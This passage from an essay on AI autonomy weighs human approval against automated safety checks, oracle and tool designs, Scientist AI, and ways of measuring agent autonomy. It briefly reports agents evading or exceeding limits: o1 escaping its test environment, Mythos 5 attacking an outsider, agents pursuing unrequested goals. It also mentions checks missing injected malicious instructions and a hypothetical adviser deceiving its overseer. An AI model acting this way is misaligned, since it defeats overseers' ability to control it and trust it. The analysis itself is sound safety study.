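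In one respect, though, general agents are easier to supervise than cars. A car on a busy road can't wait two minutes while someone considers its next move, but an agent that is about to delete a database usually can. Evidence that people are bad at taking over a moving car therefore doesn't show that they would be bad at reviewing a few important decisions with plenty of time.

### Calculating expected harm

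A simple formula can show when replacing a person with an automated check reduces harm:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is dangerous × chance that the check misses it × damage per missed action

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous action that gets through costs £500. We can assume that human approval misses 86% of dangerous actions and an automated check misses 11%, the rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

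| Arrangement | Dangerous actions | Missed | Damage from each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval, 10,000 actions | 10 | 8.6 | £500 | £4,300 |
| Automated check, 10,000 actions | 10 | 1.1 | £500 | £550 |
| Automated check, 80,000 actions | 80 | 8.8 | £500 | £4,400 |
| Automated check, 10,000 actions, greater damage | 10 | 1.1 | £5,000 | £5,500 |
| Automated check, 30,000 actions, greater damage | 30 | 3.3 | £1,500 | £4,950 |

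For the same work, the automated check reduces expected harm by almost nine-tenths. But if agents no longer have to wait for people, the company will probably give them more to do. Total expected harm would return to its earlier level once they took about eight times as many actions (0.86 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 7.8). The company would also get about eight times as much work done, so the harm per action would still be much lower. Whether the total or the rate matters more depends on who suffers the harm, because the extra work doesn't compensate a customer who loses money.

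The best choice can change when each error does more damage. If a missed action costs £1 million under either arrangement, expected harm is £8.6 million with human approval and £1.1 million with the automated check. The check is still better, but the company probably shouldn't accept either figure. It would do better to remove the agents' ability to take that action.

Extra autonomy can also increase the damage from each missed action. An approver who lets a bad refund through may notice the next one and stop the agent, while an unattended agent can repeat the mistake all night. If each missed action therefore does ten times the damage, the automated check results in more harm than human approval, even with the same number of actions. Smaller increases can combine to have the same effect, for example if the number of actions and the damage from each both triple. The check remains better only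 while the factors by which actions, danger and damage increase multiply to less than 7.8.

That threshold depends a lot on how well people catch dangerous actions. The participants in Yan's experiment, who saw plain descriptions of only 18 actions, missed about 40% of those that went beyond the task. At that miss rate, the automated check would lose its advantage before the number of actions quadrupled. If the company removes the human approver and puts nothing in their place, every dangerous action gets through. For the same amount of work, that raises expected harm by only 16% if the approver was missing 86% of dangerous actions, but by 150% if they were missing 40%.

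The formula gives an average, which can be misleading when errors come in groups. If an automated check allows one dangerous command, it may allow the same command from every copy of the agent. A company might then go several years without a loss and then have one that bankrupts it. Attackers can also look for commands the check misses, so the 11% figure may not hold for long.

### When more autonomy means more risk

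A step up in autonomy adds risk when it removes a check that was catching errors, or when it leads to more extra activity or damage than a better check can offset. When the shop's developer stops writing her own tests and approves finished repairs instead, she loses a chance to notice that customers sometimes buy the same gift twice. If she later stops approving requests she wasn't reading anyway, she loses much less, and a good automated check could make the shop safer than before.

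Risk can also fall when a system becomes reliable enough that it no longer needs a person to intervene. This is the strongest argument for moving from a car that needs constant supervision to one that needs none, though it applies only on roads where the car has proved reliable. The riskiest designs are often those that still depend on a person who no longer has the attention, practice or time to help. Human-factors researchers are right to worry about this problem, which can occur at any level that relies on human intervention, including Level 5 if the only protection is an off-switch that nobody is ready to use.

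Average error rates leave out some of the risks at Level 5. An official who approves 999 lawful orders without much thought may still refuse the one that would help a president stay in power illegally. A test based on routine mistakes would make that official look almost useless, and a check trained on dangerous computer commands might not flag the order.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents that can get around the limits on what they do, because nobody can then say how much damage a single missed action might cause. An 11% miss rate is a great improvement when the worst outcome is a wrong refund, but it would be far too high if a miss could destroy a hospital's patient records and every backup.

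## Must a superhuman system be fully autonomous?

A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms every human at it. Its level of autonomy depends on who starts the work, who steers it and who acts on the answer. The definition of superhuman therefore allows a system to work at any autonomy level from 1 to 5.

People who argue for powerful AI with little autonomy usually want such a system to be possible and safe, and to stay that way once people are using it. Possibility, safety and permanence each need separate evidence. Chess programs show that a machine can be superhuman at chess while doing nothing until someone asks. They provide almost no evidence about whether a superhuman adviser to a government would be safe, or how long ministers would keep reading its advice before acting on it.

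### Superhuman systems that wait for a question

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human. Someone studying a lost game can enter a position and get the best moves and an estimate of who is winning. The player decides which positions to enter and what to learn from them, so the program works at Level 2. If a programmer connects it to an online account, the same program can play equally strong chess at Level 5, accepting challenges and playing all night with nobody watching.

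AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Morris and colleagues list protein folding under Level 4, where the AI drives the work. But a biologist who submits one sequence, looks at the predicted shape and decides which experiment to run is using AlphaFold as a consultant. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people don't usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it only makes predictions.

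Some tasks do require autonomy because they must be done faster than a person can respond. A program that outperforms human traders by trading shares within a few millionths of a second would lose that advantage if a person had to approve each trade.

Unlike a chess program, a general system has to be able to work alone to be superhuman at all its tasks if those tasks include running a company for a year without help. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines full AGI as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at or above expert level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must be more capable than large organisations of people. Both definitions concern what a system could do, so its owners could still require it to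 wait for approval.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical results that no person had reached, with very different amounts of human involvement.

| Result | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A mathematician guided the approach | Claude worked with the mathematician and pulled ahead near the end |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | Supplied about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each | An unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems |
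| Navier–Stokes problem, September | OpenAI and an outside mathematician disagree about this | About 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours |

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the prime numbers fall. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work seems to have started at Level 3 and ended at Level 4.

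A single level can't describe both OpenAI's search for proofs and their publication. The search ran at Level 5, because the model worked through most of its problems without anyone steering it. It made progress on about 9% of the problems. But a manuscript has no effect until someone acts on it, and OpenAI decided what to post.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth outside force can make them "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of non-stop work, so no person could have followed more than a tiny part of it. It is less clear how much the agents achieved alone. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies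 having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea before the agents started.

The problems and models differed between these cases, so they aren't a controlled experiment. Still, the most famous result came from the arrangement with the closest human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system must work alone to go beyond what people can do. Claude might have found the proof without Alpöge, but Alpöge's involvement didn't prevent it.

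### Why people can rely on a proof they couldn't have written

Mathematicians can accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Reading the proof at one line per second would take a person more than two years of full-time work. Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

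People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different claim. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and experts can read them closely. The kernel also checks the last line as strictly as the first, unlike the paid testers who missed more dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

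This is effective oversight, and it works equally well whether a person guided the search or 10,000 agents ran it alone. But it covers only the result. Agents could break into somebody's computers to get more processing power and still produce a valid proof. Many results also come without such a check. Only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code, and the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, which proof checkers are good at catching.

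Mathematics is unusual in how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In other fields, checking is slower or less complete. A laboratory can test AlphaFold's prediction by measuring the real protein, which may take months. A government that follows an AI's economic advice may wait years for the results, and it can't rerun those years to see what would have happened without the advice.

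Software falls in between. A computer can prove that a program meets its specification, but people have to write the specification. A proof checker could have confirmed that the flawed repair to the shop's checkout followed its rule for spotting duplicates, even though the rule was wrong.

### Oracles, tools and services

Several writers have proposed keeping powerful AI in an advisory role. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined *oracles*, systems that only answer questions, in *Superintelligence* (2014). The essayist Gwern Branwen summarises the analysis in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle is fairly easy to confine, and people can check some of its answers with little effort. Where checking takes a lot of effort, they can check a random sample.

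Checking a random sample of an oracle's answers is likely to catch common errors but not rare ones. If 2% of the answers are wrong, checking 100 at random will reveal at least one error about 87% of the time. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 will include a dangerous one only about 1% of the time. Bostrom also worried that an oracle with the goal of answering correctly might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

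Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for a *tool* that has no such goal. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He argued that a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user. People confine an oracle because it might have aims of its own, but Karnofsky thought a tool would have none and so would not need confining.

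One objection is that a system could choose an explanation because of how it will affect the reader. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion under Karnofsky's post, someone imagines a medical AI whose report is so frightening that it harms the patient who reads it. The reply is that a tool would work out the answer separately from the wording, so the effect on the reader would never count in favour of a report. This requirement is sensible, but someone has to build a system that meets it, and a language model produces the answer and the wording together.

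In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*. He expected that many specialised services, including some that develop new ones, would together be able to do whatever a superintelligent agent could. For the payment fault, one service might diagnose the problem, another write the repair and another try to break it, each with a limited task and no goal beyond it. The autonomy of the whole system depends on who or what passes work between the services. The developer stays in charge if she does this herself, but if software does it, the services together could run at Level 5, even though each does only a small job on request.

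Drexler didn't claim that services would make agents impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It also argues that others could use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) focuses on the combination of high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. AlphaFold has only high intelligence, while a driverless taxi has high autonomy but little generality. Aguirre considers a system with all three uniquely hard to control, and wants governments to prevent companies from building one, partly by limiting computing power and making developers liable for harm. His alternative, which he also calls tool AI, consists of narrow systems and general ones that are only "human-competitive", under guaranteed control. He would therefore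 accept a superhuman AlphaFold, but his proposal doesn't include a superhuman general adviser.

A user can add autonomy to an intelligent, general system fairly easily, so keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart may not last. That is a reason for Aguirre to rely on law as well as design, and it explains why he proposes limiting the general systems themselves rather than trusting people to use superhuman ones carefully.

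### Does a system have to act in order to learn?

Branwen challenges the claim that an advisory system could be as capable as an agent. Agents can choose what to learn from, and good choices make learning much faster. Suppose a system has to find a secret whole number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether the number is above a given value. If the system chooses each question based on the previous answers, it can halve the possibilities every time and needs at most ten questions. If someone else picks the questions at random, the system needs about 1,500 on average to be certain.

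Chai and Railton make a similar argument using AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

But a system can learn from actions that don't take place in the outside world. AlphaZero learned by making moves in a simulated game, and people could then use it as an adviser like any other chess program. Many of Branwen's examples, such as choosing which data to train on or which part of an image to examine, also take place inside the computer. They are good evidence for letting a system make choices while it learns, but they don't show that it needs to send emails or spend money without approval.

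The argument is stronger in sciences that lack good simulations. Krishnan (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observes that most scientific benchmarks for AI give no feedback from physical experiments, and recommends training on scientific simulations. Where simulations are poor, a system has to learn from real experiments, but it could still propose each one and let a person decide whether to run it. If an experiment takes a week and the decision takes an hour, the person slows the research by less than 1%.

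The claim that agents can always match tools is about the best possible versions of each, and it depends on an agent being able to learn when not to act. Even if the claim is true, a tool that is worse than the best agent could still be far better than any human.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", the most detailed design for a powerful system that doesn't pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues want to use it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and study how to build more intelligent systems safely.

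LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, treats agency as a combination of goals, intelligence and the actions open to a system. It wants to increase the intelligence while limiting the goals and the actions. A system that is "non-agentic" in this sense can still have a lot of autonomy. If Scientist AI checked an agent's actions all day and blocked the dangerous ones, it would be working without a person's involvement, even though it could only allow or refuse them.

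*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context. The paper proposes two departures from the way companies train chatbots.

The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. Suppose an engineer's report reads "The bridge is safe." Software would rewrite this as "The engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", with the date and source. That statement is true even if the bridge is unsafe. "The bridge is safe" becomes a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence, since the engineer may be right or may have wanted to please a client. The Predictor could learn that people sometimes lie to please clients without learning to do it itself.

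Developers would also score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people use its answers, so flattery would not improve its score. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a chatbot to please people teaches it to "care" about the consequences of what it writes, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

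chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors were grouped by their training scores, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

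They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. An agent planning to take over a power grid might need the Predictor to approve 20 dangerous steps. If random errors hid the danger of each step 10% of the time, they would hide all 20 only once in 10²⁰ attempts. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards causing harm. But nobody has measured either number, and a dangerous pattern could happen to correlate with something that training does reward.

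The theorem also doesn't cover harm from serious honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It measures danger by what the data support, so an honest Predictor may approve a poisonous chemical if nothing in the data suggests that it is poisonous. The software for separating facts from claims so far exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that this funding, in Canadian dollars, is for the next stage.

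Even an honest forecast can influence events. If the Predictor forecasts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it forecasts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there, allowing the bank to survive. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate. The 2025 proposal was to have the Predictor forecast events in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes the influence, but people want forecasts about the world they live in, where they will act on what they hear.

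In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. Separate code then applies a set of rules to choose among the accurate ones. Whoever writes the rules still influences whether the bank survives, but other people can read the rules and object to them.

### Goals that nobody asked for

Limiting a system's autonomy restricts what it does, but doesn't change what it would try to do with more autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to solve harder problems. Hard problems involve setbacks, so training rewards models that persist and find ways around obstacles. These models can also find ways around obstacles that people put there on purpose. In one of the website's examples, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment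 to fix a faulty test.

Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's test fits this account, since the model kept attacking an outsider while trying to complete its task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes other recent incidents in which agents worked together towards goals nobody had specified.

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that developers had trained all these systems to complete tasks and given them tools. The incidents are evidence against that kind of training, which Scientist AI is meant to replace. But a Predictor might need to plan internally to solve hard problems, for instance to decide which line of argument to follow, and the planning process might acquire aims of its own.

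Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would leave traces. The Predictor can explain its estimates through intermediate statements, each with its own probability. A harmful aim would have to either appear in those statements or distort many safety predictions, which would lower the Predictor's training score. They acknowledge that some of the Predictor's internal "beliefs" might never appear in words. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the system will have the same alignment failures as agents.

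Only experiments can settle this question. The mathematical work of 2026 shows that existing models can do superhuman work with people closely involved, but the safety theorem applies to a different kind of model, which nobody has yet built at that scale.

### When nobody can judge the advice

Suppose a finance minister asks a superhuman adviser how to prevent a banking crisis and gets a 40-step plan. She can reject it, so the system is only a consultant. But neither she nor her officials know why step 23 comes before step 24. If the last 50 plans worked, rejecting this one would probably be a mistake, so she approves it and will approve the next one too.

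The minister's oversight is nominal. She would reject an obviously absurd plan, but she couldn't tell a serious error from a brilliant idea that she doesn't understand. The adviser is in effect governing, although it never acts without permission. A tired developer who rubber-stamps a dangerous command could find it by taking the time to look, but the minister could study the plan for a month and still not know whether it contained a serious error.

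Branwen expects people to check an adviser less as they come to trust it, and cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most. Overruling the adviser isn't a good general solution, because people tend to make the results worse when they intervene in a task that an AI does much better than they do. Falling costs could also give governments far more superhuman advice than anyone has time to read. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if the cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years.

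The minister can oversee the adviser more effectively without matching its abilities. She can ask for a plan that she can test on one small bank and reverse, even if the adviser rates it slightly lower than another. She can ask it to predict what will happen after each step, and stop if the predictions are wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI to justify each part of an argument in more depth, as scientists do in peer review. A second AI, ideally built on a different model, could also look for flaws.

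These methods are better at catching honest errors than deliberate deception. An adviser with a hidden aim could make accurate predictions for years and mislead the minister only once, when it mattered. The minister's staff could test her checks by planting errors in some plans, but they could plant only errors that people can think of.

### How easily a predictor becomes an agent

Turning a question-answering system into an agent takes little extra code. A short program can list some possible actions, query the system for how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, record what happens and repeat. The program as a whole can then act on the world without a person, even though the system inside it still only answers questions.

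In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that an honest predictor could become a capable agent if the program also checked whether each action was safe. The goal would then be in code that people can read instead of inside a neural network. He believes that similar mathematical guarantees will apply, but the July 2026 paper doesn't extend its theorem to such agents. He acknowledges that someone could remove the safety check.

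A tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is one of the most useful resources available to people who ask it for the best plan. If the shop's developer asks how to repair the checkout by morning, the best answer may well be "Give me access and let me do it". The AI need not want power to give that answer. The developer can refuse, or ask only for plans that people can carry out, but she may have to accept a slower repair.

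How much a person slows a system depends on their share of the total time. Removing a person who accounts for half the time doubles the speed, while removing one who accounts for a tenth raises it by only about 11%. In Branwen's example, a human check takes up half the delay in a trading system. With the check in place, even an instant program would only double the system's speed, so a competitor that removes the check has a huge advantage. A laboratory that waits a week for each experiment gains almost nothing by removing an hour of human review.

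People can also lose their place because they stop being useful. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand. In ordinary chess, people still choose the moves because organisers ban computer help during games. Players accept weaker moves because they want to see what people can do.

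Low autonomy is therefore more likely to last where a human check is little burden, or where people value the check enough to enforce a rule requiring it. Such a rule is harder to maintain between rival companies or armies, since each may fear that the others will break it. Bengio told Wiblin that this is why technical safety isn't enough, and that countries would need to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

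## How much autonomy are AI systems given, and what limits it?

Companies rarely publish how much autonomy their AI systems have, so researchers have to estimate it by reading an agent's code, testing how much help it needs, or studying records of how people use it. Each method is incomplete. In discussions of autonomy, people most often quote the length of task an AI can complete, but that measures capability rather than autonomy.

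### Reading an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents without running them, which is cheap and can't cause an accident. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and three raters scored each one on five attributes. The table's last column shows how well the raters agreed, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

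| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the host machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Order of work | Fixed in advance | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
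| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The first two attributes describe agency more than autonomy. The fourth is the closest to autonomy, and AutoGen has a setting for it with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". The setting can be misleading, because "always" makes the agent ask for input after every step, but a developer can add an automatic reply that lets it continue if nobody answers after a delay. Sheridan and Verplank put waiting for an answer and continuing without one on different steps of their scale.

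Agents made of several parts are also hard to score. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one component consults a person and the others don't. The raters decided that Dream Team never consults the user and that GraphRAG always does, perhaps because Dream Team turns to the person only as a fallback, while GraphRAG gets its main input from the person.

Code also can't show whether the user reads the agent's requests before approving them.

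### Finding the least help an agent needs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI helps the agent if needed. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the helper starts approving and rejecting actions, then answers questions, then shares the work, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

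Suppose an agent must repair 90% of payment faults correctly. It repairs 70% alone, 78% when a developer approves its actions, and 93% when she also answers its questions, so it would be rated at the consultant level.

This result depends on the target and the helper. With a target of 75%, the same agent would get the approver level, and a helper who knew nothing about payments might never get it to 90%. The test also measures how much help the agent needs, not how much autonomy its owner allows. Even if a shop required approval for every action, an agent that could pass alone would still get the observer level. Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure and don't report trying it.

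### Why time horizons measure capability

To estimate an AI agent's "time horizon", METR, a research group that tests AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. People often read it as the length of time an AI can work alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects that reading. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over 20.

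The time horizon of nearly five hours reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model worked. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Every agent in these tests works without help, so only the difficulty of the tasks varies, not the level of autonomy. The model's time horizon would be the same whether a company used it to answer occasional questions or to run its servers overnight.

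None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person, as one of the method's main authors points out (METR, 2026). We therefore can't tell whether a model with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. The tests also measure the strongest models poorly, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

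### What usage records show

Usage records come closest to measuring the autonomy people actually give AI. Anthropic's February 2026 study used records of whole sessions from one product, Claude Code. It also used 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from thousands of customers of the company's public API, through which other businesses build on its models, but the company couldn't join these calls into sessions. To protect privacy, the records were classified by Claude rather than by a person.

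The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and new users gave the agent smaller tasks.

The same study found that experienced users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users but interrupt more, which Anthropic sees as a shift from approving to monitoring. The reasons for interrupting suggest that users monitor mostly to get the work right. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

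On the API, 73% of tool calls seemed to have some form of human involvement. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none, and even a correct classification doesn't show that the person checked the action. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. However, people may check a compiler once it is finished, which a record of single calls wouldn't show.

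Newer records come from outside Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share them. *AI Agent Autonomy* (Jellyfish Research) analysed data from companies that use Jellyfish's software to measure productivity. All the figures below are for Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
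|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 45 seconds per turn | 20 seconds per turn | 1 minute per session |
| Exceeded by one in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes, at the January peak | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns, by experience | 4.5% of turns | Not reported |
| Agent asks for clarification | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns | Not reported |

The sources agree that long unattended runs are rare but disagree about whether the AI or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted it, and cited this as a sign that the model limits its own autonomy. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers interrupted the AI more often than it asked them questions. Neither sample is typical, and the programmers in the Baumann study were early adopters working on public projects.

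Counting interruptions also misses most of the supervision in the open-source sessions. After about 46% of prompts, users let the agent finish its turn and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Checking results afterwards is sensible for unreleased code, but it is too late if the agent has already issued a refund.

Another measure of human involvement is who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took an average of around ten actions per prompt, with about five for novices and 12 for experts. This fits the idea that people who know a subject well can hand over bigger pieces of work. These figures exclude automated sessions with no user present, where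 the most autonomous work happens.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a *deployment overhang*. It cites three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were getting more out of the models they already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR's time horizon of nearly five hours was also far longer than the longest turns.

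The comparison with METR is the weakest evidence for an overhang, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. An agent that completes in 40 minutes a task that takes a human five hours would produce a five-hour time horizon and a 40-minute turn, even with no overhang. The steady growth also has other explanations. People may switch to new models gradually, and a long turn may contain little work. Jellyfish describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The models used by the staff improved during those months, so the models' autonomy may have kept up with their capability instead of lagging behind it.

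How much autonomy a system "could handle" also depends on how often it may fail. METR's author notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of human work, as in Ord's model, a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes implies a 98% time horizon of about eight minutes:

289 × ln 0.98 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 8.4

This is a rough guide, since METR's tests can't measure such high reliability directly. But it shows that the same model can have an overhang when a programmer uses it to try out ideas in a sandbox and none when a shop uses it to send refunds. A gap may also be deliberate, as when Zheng and colleagues kept ExxonMobil's systems below the level their capability allowed.

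### What pushes autonomy up

Waiting for people slows agents down. If a job needs half an hour of computing and 60 approvals, and a busy user takes two minutes to answer each request, the job takes two and a half hours.

The delay matters more when one person runs several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. During one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once. Only 11% of OpenAI's staff kept to one, and 29% had at least five running at some point. Among the busiest 1% of staff, agents worked a combined 71 hours per person in an average day. Someone working an eight-hour day can give each hour of agent work less than seven minutes of attention. Human involvement in each agent's work therefore falls as people add agents, even if nobody changes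 a setting.

OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex and know it unusually well, so other workplaces may not use it the same way. But outside users are also giving agents bigger tasks. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

These pressures combined in August 2026, when Claude Code changed its default. Until then, the program asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands (instructions that run directly on the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely.

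From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check instead, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. The check allows actions it classifies as safe. When it blocks one, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. In late October the company began extending this default to most Claude apps.

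The new default adds a safeguard for people who had switched off every prompt, but for people who used to read the prompts, it replaces their review with an automated check. Anthropic's main evidence that this change is worthwhile is its experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands that the check caught. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

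Defaults have a large effect because many people never change them. Anthropic acknowledged in February that new users approved actions manually partly because the product was set up that way. The default now favours autonomy, so a newcomer who never opens the settings will give the agent far more autonomy than a newcomer did in July.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons. It advertises the new default as a way to make leaving its models running for hours more practical, and businesses that use the check produce more code. OpenAI's Codex has a similar automated reviewer, so a competing product that kept asking about every action would seem slow. Competition can also improve the checks. Anthropic paid an outside firm to test both products against web pages and files containing hidden malicious instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on,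 while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon after the test.

### Should the law require approval for every action?

Anthropic argued in its February study that the law shouldn't require people to approve each action an agent takes. It said such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that lawmakers should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, because such a law would have ruled out the August change of default and slowed its product. But some of the evidence that people stop reading frequent requests comes from outside Anthropic.

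One argument for approval rules is that they are easier to enforce than a requirement that a user be "in a position to intervene." An inspector can easily check whether a program waited for a person's answer, but the other standard is vague, and a company could claim that a sleeping user met it. An approval rule that binds every company also removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. Finally, an approver who misses most dangerous commands may still refuse to help with an obvious crime.

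People can also review approval requests fairly well when the requests are few and clear, as they were in Yan's experiment. Approving each action worked better there than writing rules in advance. Participants added late to the rule-writing group don't explain the difference, because among the original participants the rule-writers still blocked 25 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task. Asking people at the moment of action therefore seems to have some value that a general policy lacks.

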